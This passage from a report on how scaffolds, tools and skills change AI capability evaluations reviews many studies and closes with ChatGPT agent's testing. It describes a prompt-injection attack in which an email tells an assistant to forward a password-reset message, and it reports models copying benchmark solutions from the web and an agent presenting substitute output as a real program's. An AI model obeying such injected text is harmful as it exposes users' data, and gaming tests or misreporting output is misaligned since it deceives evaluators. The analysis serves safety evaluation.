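| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4.3 |

Nearly all of the large gap for Opus 4.7 is between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, so the tools could account for most of it. The search tool also used each provider's own search service where one existed. Starace found that the gain over ReAct was clearest for Anthropic's models, but differences between the search services could explain this just as well as differences between the models.

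Even with equal tools, organisation made a large difference in two cases. Haiku did twice as well with the rater as with the fixed plan, and Gemini did best with the fixed plan. At Level 1, the gap in the same comparison was 25 points for Haiku and 3 or less for every other model. This fits the idea that weaker models depend more on organisation, though Gemini at Level 2 is a counterexample.

Missing data also make the size of the gap uncertain, though not its existence. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them with Anthropic's models, mainly because of a software fault in handling results from web pages. The 28-point figure excludes the attempts with this fault. Counting every unfinished attempt as wrong reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points, while counting all 46 unfinished attempts in the planner-actor-rater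 scaffold as correct raises it to about 32.

Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, although his registered plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help more when the model isn't already reasoning at length before it acts, so the results are a weak guide to how much the same scaffolds would help these models in normal use.

### Differences in cost

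A much cheaper scaffold can be more dangerous than another with the same success rate. Suppose an attacker's agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attacker can recognise a success. With a scaffold that costs a quarter as much, the attacker can make four attempts for the same money. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks, to compare 18 models in a general-purpose scaffold with the same models in other scaffolds, most of them designed for one benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

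Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, apparently the reverse of the Harbor-Index result. But they first removed the variation associated with cost, so the two analyses measured different things. More capable models often cost more, so this adjustment probably removed part of the advantage of better models. Most scaffolds in their data also ran on only one benchmark, which makes the scaffold's effect hard to separate from the benchmark's. They used existing leaderboard results rather than running new experiments, and they acknowledge that some specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere.

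In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on the same 50 command-line tasks, for 300 attempts in all. For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance. However, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

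That ratio is probably too high, because the scaffolds counted their own tokens and may have counted them differently. With one of the models, Goose recorded 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 24 of the 50, at an average of 18 turns per attempt. This gives

28,142 × 24 ÷ 50 ÷ 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn.

A coding agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. In Liu and Han's study, even the leanest scaffold sent about 800 tokens of fixed instructions and tool descriptions before any work had been done. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose does report a total, but reporting a total doesn't make the ratio robust if that total covers different things from the one it is compared with.

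All three scaffolds had a 15-minute limit on each attempt, but Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had to stop after 40 turns. This difference matters less than the counting, since most OpenCode attempts ended before 40 turns.

Tokens also differ in price. Providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed, and repeated conversation makes up nearly all of an agent's input. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found smaller differences. On the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenCode, which used the most tokens in Vats and Golev's study, was the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash.

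### Why the results differ

The measured gain from a scaffold depends most on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look amazing compared with one that allowed no tool calls. Brilliantov and colleagues found a large gain when they started from a model that could only reply with a program, and none when they started from a model with a command line. METR's simple scaffolds already let the model act and see the results, so Claude Code and Codex could add little new access.

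This suggests separating scaffolds that give a model access to something from scaffolds that only organise its steps. Internet access alone can outweigh every other difference. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from the software project's page in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. The way a model reaches information can matter too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. One model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's policy, and 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work.

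The effect of changing the scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research by running its code, and 0.151 on a test of web browsing. Both estimates are uncertain, but the difference is plausible because coding scaffolds mostly provide the same command line, while there are many ways to show a web page to a model.

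Budget can change the result of a comparison even when the scaffold stays the same. MLEvolve makes many separate calls to a model, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, each call took so long that the scaffold completed an average of 18.5 steps in 24 hours. At the medium setting it completed 62.8, and its medal rate on ten tasks rose from zero to 25%. A tester who assumed that more reasoning is always better and used only the highest setting would have missed this improvement.

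Finally, a model may do best in the scaffold it trained in. *DCAS* measured this for open-weight coding models. One model fine-tuned in the OpenHands scaffold solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a drop of 29 points. The model it started from dropped only 11 points, from 25.2% to 14.0%. Another fine-tuned model fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read.

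It is less clear whether this happens with the leading commercial models. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style jobs in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt the two to each other. But METR found no advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and Liu and Han found at most a small one for Opus 5.5. If this kind of training creates an advantage, it doesn't appear on every task.

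### Do stronger models make scaffolds irrelevant?

Brilliantov and colleagues believe that training models as agents replaces hand-built scaffolding. Their results fit this view, since MLEvolve helped the weakest model but fell behind Malena with stronger ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and there was likewise less left to gain as the weaker model improved. Liu and Han cite a study that kept the model fixed across 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled.

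The claim is too broad if it covers access to tools, because a stronger model may gain more from a new tool. Brilliantov and colleagues compared preview and final versions of DeepSeek V4, which differ mainly in how much they were trained as coding agents. The preview versions gained almost nothing from access to a command line, while the final versions clearly benefited. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that training can make a model depend less on outside organisation and gain more from tools.

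The trend is uneven even for organisation. In *PolyWorkBench*, the score of Opus 4.8, a leading model, differed by more than 22 points between scaffolds, whereas GLM-5.1's differed by less than one. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that a small change to an agent's working procedure improved GPT-5.6 Sol's average results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and on a maze test. The same change had only small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. The games and the maze test look like settings where the model hasn't yet learned a good procedure, which is less likely in everyday coding.

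There is also a theoretical reason to expect scaffolds to keep helping. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can perform each step of a scaffold may still be unable to represent the combined computation. For example, a scaffold can record which options have failed and return to an earlier point. Without the scaffold, the model may need to be larger or take more reasoning steps to do the same. The next model may therefore not need today's scaffold, but it could still benefit from a new one. The argument doesn't establish how large the gain will be on real tasks, and the coding results suggest that it can be very small.

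Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, while Brilliantov and colleagues think the lasting advantage comes from the model. The evidence best supports a narrower version of each view. A simple scaffold with a command line is already close to the best available for strong models on coding and machine-learning tasks. It would be unwise to assume the same for unfamiliar settings, weaker models or any task where the scaffold gives the model new access.

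### What a tester with one simple scaffold can conclude

Testing a frontier model in a simple scaffold gives fairly reliable results if the tasks resemble software engineering and the scaffold provides a command line, enough time and a large token budget. A later product that only reorganises the model's steps will probably raise the score on such tasks by a few points at most. But most of the evidence comes from ordinary coding, data analysis and question answering, so this estimate may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities.

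The easiest improvement is to add one quite different scaffold and at least one rerun of the first. The second scaffold can reveal that a result depends on the scaffold, and the rerun shows how much of the difference between scaffolds is chance. To estimate a system's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues advise running several scaffolds and using the best score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the average, but for a safety decision that error is on the cautious side.

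A model's best total score in a single scaffold can understate what it can do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds, and the model solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in each. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Since the totals were equal, the model must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, so it solved 38 of the 39 (97%) in at least one. Running one scaffold twice would also have produced some of that increase. The 97% figure is more relevant for someone who can try both scaffolds and recognise a correct result.

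Testers need to check low scores differently, by reading what happened during the run. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Liu and Han describe a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who accepted the lower score without checking it would have mistaken a connection problem for a limit of the model.

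None of these checks shows what the model could do with access that the tester did not provide. Claude Code, Codex and ReAct all give the model much the same command line, so similar results across the three do not show what a specialised database or a program for designing molecules would add.

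## Tools, retrieved documents and stored skills that supply what a model lacks

In an early example of more specialised additions, two research groups independently connected GPT-4 to search, chemistry software and laboratory robots in 2023, without retraining the model. Both systems could run a real chemical reaction, and both answered many questions better than GPT-4 did alone.

### Two chemistry agents built on GPT-4

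*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called ChemCrow. Its scaffold gives GPT-4 a list of 18 tools, with a description of what each one does and what input it needs. The tools include literature search, a program that converts a chemical's name into its structure, a reaction planner, safety checks and a link to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. GPT-4 works in a ReAct loop, writing a thought about the task before it calls each tool.

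With this loop, ChemCrow planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and all four produced the expected compounds. When RoboRXN's software rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow used the error to adjust the procedure until the software accepted it.

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built a similar agent called Coscientist. GPT-4 acts as the planner and has four commands, which search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and start an experiment. The documentation command uses a common retrieval method. Boiko and colleagues converted each section of a robot's manual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the planner sends a query, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the sections whose numbers are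 closest.

GPT-4 needed the manual for one of the robot's modules, because the module came out after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 got a command name wrong in its first program for the module. It then looked up the right name and corrected the program, and the experiment produced both compounds the researchers had asked for. People moved the sample plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Coscientist also wrote a working program for a remote laboratory whose programming language GPT-4 had never learned.

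In both systems, GPT-4 made the plan, chose the tools, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The tools supplied facts, made exact conversions, predicted reaction routes and carried out physical actions. Neither part would have been enough alone, because GPT-4 could not reliably convert a chemical name into a structure, and a reaction planner has no way to determine that a literature search should come first.

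Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone, which they told to act as an expert chemist. A panel of chemists rated ChemCrow's accuracy at 9.24 out of 10 and GPT-4's at 4.79, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks it could answer from memory, such as how to make paracetamol. When Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers, it rated those from GPT-4 alone higher because they were more fluent and looked more complete. A tester who relied on that grader would have concluded that the tools made the system worse.

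Boiko and colleagues tested web search separately by asking for syntheses of seven compounds and scoring the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that the chemistry was correct. GPT-4 with search got full marks in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin, and was the only system to reach 3 for ibuprofen. On two very common compounds, it did worse than some models without search. GPT-3.5 with the same search tool did worse than GPT-4 with it, mainly because it failed to follow instructions on how to format its answers. The tool's benefit therefore depended on a general skill unrelated to chemistry. Both groups evaluated their own systems on small sets of tasks, and Boiko and colleagues acknowledged that the scoring was subjective, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

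Later systems do much more work on each task. Kosmos, an autonomous research system described in *Speak to a Protein* (2026), runs for hours, reads thousands of papers and executes tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task. These figures don't show how much Kosmos gains over its underlying model. Some areas of laboratory chemistry have moved more slowly. Another 2026 review, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, describes most work applying language models to catalysts as proof of concept, with restricted tasks, hand-picked tools and heavy human supervision.

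### Knowledge kept out of training and put back in the input

Web search gave GPT-4 facts that it happened to lack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept certain facts out of models' training data. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models that would survive fine-tuning.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

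The test questions covered biology that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge, but the filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the remaining questions. They did no better than chance on a version of the test that scored each answer separately.

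O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtering withstood 10,000. Each attempt took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so this is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The researchers think a real attacker would have more trouble finding good training text than paying for the computing time.

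The filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone gave it to them. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. In the closed-book test the models saw only the question, and in the open-book test they also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book test.

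A closed-book test misses this because it measures only one of the three quantities that determine how well the model does with a search tool. Let c be the model's accuracy without the right passage, o its accuracy with it, and r the chance that the search finds it. If a failed search does no harm, the system's accuracy is

r × o + (1 − r) × c.

Suppose that c is 0.3, o is 0.9 and r is 0.7. The system then answers 72% of questions correctly, compared with 30% on the closed-book test. More elicitation improves the estimate of c but not of r, which depends on the search engine and the document collection.

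O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. If a search tool can find the information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This objection is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, as it was in their test, but less convincing for a system like Kosmos, which can read far more papers than a person has time for. The open-book test was also easy by design. It shows that filtering left the models' reading ability intact, but not that the models could carry out a research project.

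Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, did reduce the models' ability to use the passages. It trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. However, no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the same weakness could be an advantage for models that people can use only online. A developer could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a specialised library only for trusted users. The closed-book result would be a reasonable guide to what the public can do with the model, but not to what trusted users can do.

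### How an agent writes, stores and reuses a procedure

The documents in these experiments came from other people. An agent can also save a procedure of its own and find it again later, usually as a skill. A skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe how current coding scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, load skills. If the agent writes the skill itself, the whole cycle goes roughly as follows:

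1. The agent works out how to do a task and writes the steps into a file, with a name and a short description at the top. It may also save a script that does part of the work.
2. The scaffold keeps the file in a folder that remains after the session ends.
3. A new session starts, and the model's context contains nothing from the earlier work. The scaffold scans the folder and adds only the name and description of each skill to the context.
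4. The model compares the descriptions with its new task and asks for a skill that seems to fit.
5. The scaffold loads the full instructions, and the model follows them, opening the scripts and other files as it needs them.

Persistent memory can be simpler because it may skip the choice in step 4. Claude Code, for example, loads the project's instruction file and the agent's notes to itself at the start of every session.

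A scaffold can supply new information from a file without changing the model's parameters. Training the information into the parameters instead can fail in a way that is easy to miss. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of the Qwen3 model a single training update on invented facts. The correct answers became more probable, but the models never produced them when asked an open question. A file avoids this problem because the scaffold can put its exact words in the model's context.

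Testers normally want repeated attempts at a task to be independent, but an agent with memory may be able to read notes from its first attempt during its second. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues say that each run needs a new session and workspace, must not share history, caches or memory with other runs, and must not pass anything it writes to a later one. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but the results then describe an agent with no notes from earlier jobs, while a customer's agent may have notes from hundreds. A developer can keep its product closer to the tested system by switching memory off, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025.

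### What skills written by people add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written for that kind of problem. Each combination attempted every task three times in each condition. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with large differences between fields.

| Field | Tasks | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) |
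|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, in which models see a great deal of code and mathematics but few of the detailed working procedures of a specialised laboratory or a security team. On one intrusion-detection task, the skill raised the success rate from 0% to 81.5%. Science and cybersecurity are also the fields in which developers test most carefully for dangerous capabilities. The benchmark's tasks are ordinary professional work, but the results suggest that a few pages of good instructions can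 matter more in these fields than in software engineering, where most scaffold experiments take place.

The average gain of 16.6 percentage points is probably higher than a typical user would see. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each agent received the skills for its own task, whereas a user's library may contain hundreds of irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, although they doubt that extra text alone explains the gain. The benchmark's tasks have also changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so older scores are not directly comparable.

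Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops were 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task, so some of the drops may be due to chance. But Li and colleagues read the records and found plausible causes. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, and others replaced a better approach that the model would have used without them. Short skills helped much more than exhaustive ones, which raised the success rate by less than one point.

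In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tried, agents scored 8 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. However, the agents had to write the skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to record. The result is therefore only weak evidence against having an agent save a method after it has worked.

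The gain also depended on the model, but it didn't rise or fall steadily with the model's strength. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4.1 points. GLM 5.1, from the middle of the range, gained 25.7, and GPT-5.5, which had the best score without skills, gained 15.8 in the same scaffold. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, where mid-level models benefited most from improvements to their prompts, skills, memories and tools. A likely reason is that a weak model can't follow the instructions well, while a strong one already has some of the information they contain.

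The number of skills users might install is also growing quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026. They left open whether the combined effect of several skills can be predicted from their individual effects.

### Scaffolds that a stronger model writes for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), a stronger model wrote an entire scaffold for a weaker one. The test had 3,900 questions about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. The stronger model, called the builder, received 195 sample questions with their answers. It could write any code, call the weaker model and check its results on the samples before submitting the scaffold.

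GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% at best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did.

However, much of the gain came from ordinary code rather than from GPT-5.4-mini. Many builders wrote code that worked out the answers directly and called GPT-5.4-mini only for the remaining questions. The best scaffold answered 86% of the questions with code. Another, written by Claude Opus 4.7, answered practically all of them with code and scored 87.9%, so GPT-5.4-mini played almost no part in that result.

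This makes the study useful evidence of what a system built around GPT-5.4-mini can do, but poor evidence of the model's hidden abilities. The average score ranged from 56.3% with the weakest builder to 87.5% with the best, so a developer who tests a small model today can't assume that its score will hold once better builders are available. GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself, which raised its score to between 65% and 71%, so part of the gain needed no stronger model. Lin and colleagues found that weak and strong models write about equally useful updates, but their agents were revising scaffolds based on their own runs, which may be easier than designing one from nothing.

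The method also had clear failures. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76.1% without help and 87.1% on average with a scaffold, but nearly all of the gain came from one of the four question sets. The scaffold made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 pairings of a builder with a question set, mostly on questions it already answered well. A single mistake in a coded rule could also lower the score on a whole question set by tens of percentage points.

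Even with the best scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered only 70.0% of the most deeply nested questions in one set, compared with 99.9% of the simple factual ones. Nested questions ask what one character thinks another thinks, and so on. The largest gains came on stories that plainly indicate whether a character saw an event, which a short program can detect. Real tasks are often less regular, so similar gains on them are far from certain.

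### When a larger collection makes a system worse

Adding tools, skills or specialist agents to a system can also make it lose abilities. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarnessBench* by keeping the model fixed and releasing the additions in three to six stages, starting with those that the most tasks needed. They used 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office workflows and one of varied work with professional software. Once a task became possible, they retested it at each later stage, when everything it required was still available but among more alternatives.

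In Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents' performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as the number of tools grew, by 13.8% as the number of skills grew and by 46.4% as the number of specialist agents grew. These are relative changes, so a drop in the success rate from 10% to 8.8% is a 12% fall. The 46.4% figure is the least certain, partly because the project page gives 34.7% as the largest loss. The agents were also passing only about three of the 63 professional-software tasks in that part of the test, so one or two tasks can change the percentage a lot.

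Ke and colleagues also compared systems that had only the additions labelled as necessary for each task with systems that had everything released so far, and the results were more favourable. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5 completed.

| Addition | Benchmark | Necessary ones only | Everything released so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Office workflows | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Tools | Professional software | 11.6 | 12.2 |
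| Skills | Office workflows | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Skills | Professional software | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Specialist agents | Office workflows | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Specialist agents | Professional software | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The two comparisons are compatible because they have different baselines. A larger set of tools can help with some tasks by offering a solution that the benchmark's labels left out, and hurt others by giving the model more chances to choose badly. The overall success rate shows only the net effect. Choosing from more tools also took more tokens. On the office tasks, GPT-5 used 76 million with the larger set and 27 million with the smaller one.

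Extra skills made little difference to GPT-5, probably because it opened almost none of the skills on offer. When Ke and colleagues offered only the relevant skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened 82% of them and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code opened 15%. A test in which the model rarely opens its skills can't measure how much they would help a model that uses them, which may be why the SkillsBench gains are so much larger.

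Memory also gave mixed results. On the office tasks with the full set of tools, the best memory method raised GPT-5's success rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. Methods that extracted lessons from past work did better than storing the complete record, which reached 33.0%. On the professional-software tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 12.2% of the time without memory. Most memory methods did not improve on that, and storing complete records lowered the rate to 7.9%. Notes that an agent wrote when it had few tools can also lead it to use old methods after it gets better tools.

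These losses provide little protection against deliberate misuse, because someone who notices that a large collection hurts performance can remove most of it, clear the memory and try again. An ordinary customer may never make the comparison. A tester who wants to know the most a system can do therefore has to try both a short list of relevant tools and the full product. On the office tasks, the full set did better overall, even though the system failed some tasks it had solved with fewer tools.

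## ChatGPT agent: existing tools combined in one product

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which gave one model control of several tools previously found in separate products. The combined system could do work that none of those products could do alone. It also created a new risk, because attackers could hide instructions in material the agent read with one tool, and those instructions could make it misuse another.

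### What OpenAI joined

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products, deep research and Operator. Deep research read many web pages and wrote long reports, but it could not operate a website or open pages behind a login. Operator could click, scroll and type in a browser, but it was poorly suited to long analysis. ChatGPT agent added a terminal to run code. It also had connectors, which let it read a user's data in services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

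OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that the tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could pass work from one to another. For example, it could download a file from a website, edit it in the terminal and check the result in its browser. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the agent scored 68.9%, compared with 51.5% for deep research. On a set of 912 spreadsheet-editing problems, it scored 35.3%, compared with 23.3% for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

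### A new model as well as new tools

These gains can't be attributed to the tools alone, because OpenAI had also trained a new model, which the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as belonging to the same family as o3. Separating the two causes would require results for o3 with the full new set of tools, and OpenAI's published results do not include them.

The test conditions also differed in some of the published comparisons. The agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, well ahead of o3 and o4-mini. But it had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer, while the older models could only run Python scripts and had 100,000 tokens. OpenAI also ran the agent itself, while Epoch AI ran the older models.

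A few results isolate one cause. Letting the agent edit spreadsheet files directly was enough to raise its score on the spreadsheet problems from 35.3% to 45.5%. In cybersecurity, OpenAI focused on tests with browsing switched off, to stop the models from looking up published solutions. The agent did about as well as o3 on these tests, which suggests that the new training had added little in this field. The tests don't show whether the full product was better at hacking than o3, because they left out browsing, one of the main tools that OpenAI had just added.

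More tools and training did not improve accuracy on short factual questions, where the agent was right 91.4% of the time and o3 with browsing 95.4%. OpenAI found that some of the apparent errors came from possible flaws in the answer key, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed.

### "High" in biology without definitive evidence

OpenAI treated the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level and described the decision as a precaution. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push the agent past it. The decision required extra safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework, including automatic monitors that check users' messages, tool calls and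 final answers.

The test results show why OpenAI was unsure. For most of these tests it used a version of the model without refusals.

| Test | ChatGPT agent and earlier models | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Agent no better than earlier models | Average 40%, which all the models beat |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory protocols | Agent scored highest | Median expert 42%, which no model reached |
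| Tacit laboratory knowledge | All the models in the same range between two expert scores | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for experts' consensus |
| 15 hard virology questions | Agent failed them, as o3 usually did | At least one expert had answered each correctly |
| Ten questions that need a wide literature search | Agent answered 4, o3 an average of 1.5 | At least one expert had answered each correctly |

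The last two rows come from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. It found that the agent performed roughly as well as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. The ten literature questions are a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

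SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent was better than earlier models at handling single requests that combined background knowledge, experimental design and practical help. This finding is more directly relevant to the concern about combined capabilities than any score in the table. However, seven other experts whom OpenAI invited rated the agent lower on tasks that required tools than on tasks that mainly required knowledge, possibly because of technical faults. In one SecureBio test, the agent failed to install a biology program, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's.

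The product also seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. On two sets of questions, the agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual many searches and calculations. It scored below o3 on both sets. SecureBio noticed the change because it could see the agent's working steps. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model was weak in those subjects.

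OpenAI also gave people without biology training two quizzes on creating known biological threats, one with the agent and one with search engines and other ordinary resources. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one, but the study could have missed a smaller one. Participants used the product's web interface, so the study provides little evidence about what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

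### When a browser makes a test harder to read

OpenAI described the agent's results as lower bounds, as it later did with Astra's, but browsing can make a score too high. If a test's answers are online, the agent can copy them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination. It had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the laboratory-protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more of the contamination, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

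OpenAI tried to prevent such copying on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions on which the agent scored 41.6%. It blocked websites where it had seen models cheat and used another model to check everything the agent's tools returned for suspicious pages. It counted any suspicious attempt as wrong.

Turning the browser off avoids contamination from published answers, but it tests a weaker system than the one customers receive. Someone misusing the agent could also use the browser to look up methods for a real task, whereas a published answer key helps only with the test. Unpublished questions largely avoid this problem because the browser can stay on. The tacit-knowledge questions had never been public, and browsing still raised scores on them somewhat. That is better evidence of a real gain than a higher score on questions whose answers are online.

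### Three permissions that are dangerous together

None of these tests measures a hazard that comes from what the agent has permission to do. A month before the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three properties that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
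- a way to send information out

The attack works because language models follow instructions in the text they receive and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's. Web pages, emails and the user's request all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers out of a model.

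Suppose an assistant reads a user's new email and can also search old email and send messages. A stranger emails the user with instructions for the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. If the assistant follows them, the stranger can take over the user's account without breaking into anything, even though every tool worked as intended.

Taking away any one of the three properties stops this theft:

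- If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, the stranger's instruction never reaches it.
- If it can't open private mail, it may obey but has nothing worth forwarding.
- If it can't send anything to an unapproved address, it may find the password-reset email, but the stranger never receives it.

Each of these versions still has risks. An attacker may control a trusted friend's account, an assistant without private data can send spam, and one that can't send anything can give its user a false summary. But the theft needs every step to succeed, so making any one step impossible prevents it, however easily the model is tricked.

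When all three properties are present, the user depends on the model and any filters to resist attacks. In OpenAI's tests, the agent's model, using its visual browser, ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for Operator running on o3. It resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch sensitive data and send it out, compared with 75% for Operator on o3. If attempts at such an attack were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 70% of the time.

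These figures cover difficult attacks on the model alone, without the product's other defences, but they show that the agent was weakest against attacks that used several of its permissions in sequence. Willison distrusts filters because, even if a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

### What OpenAI held back at launch

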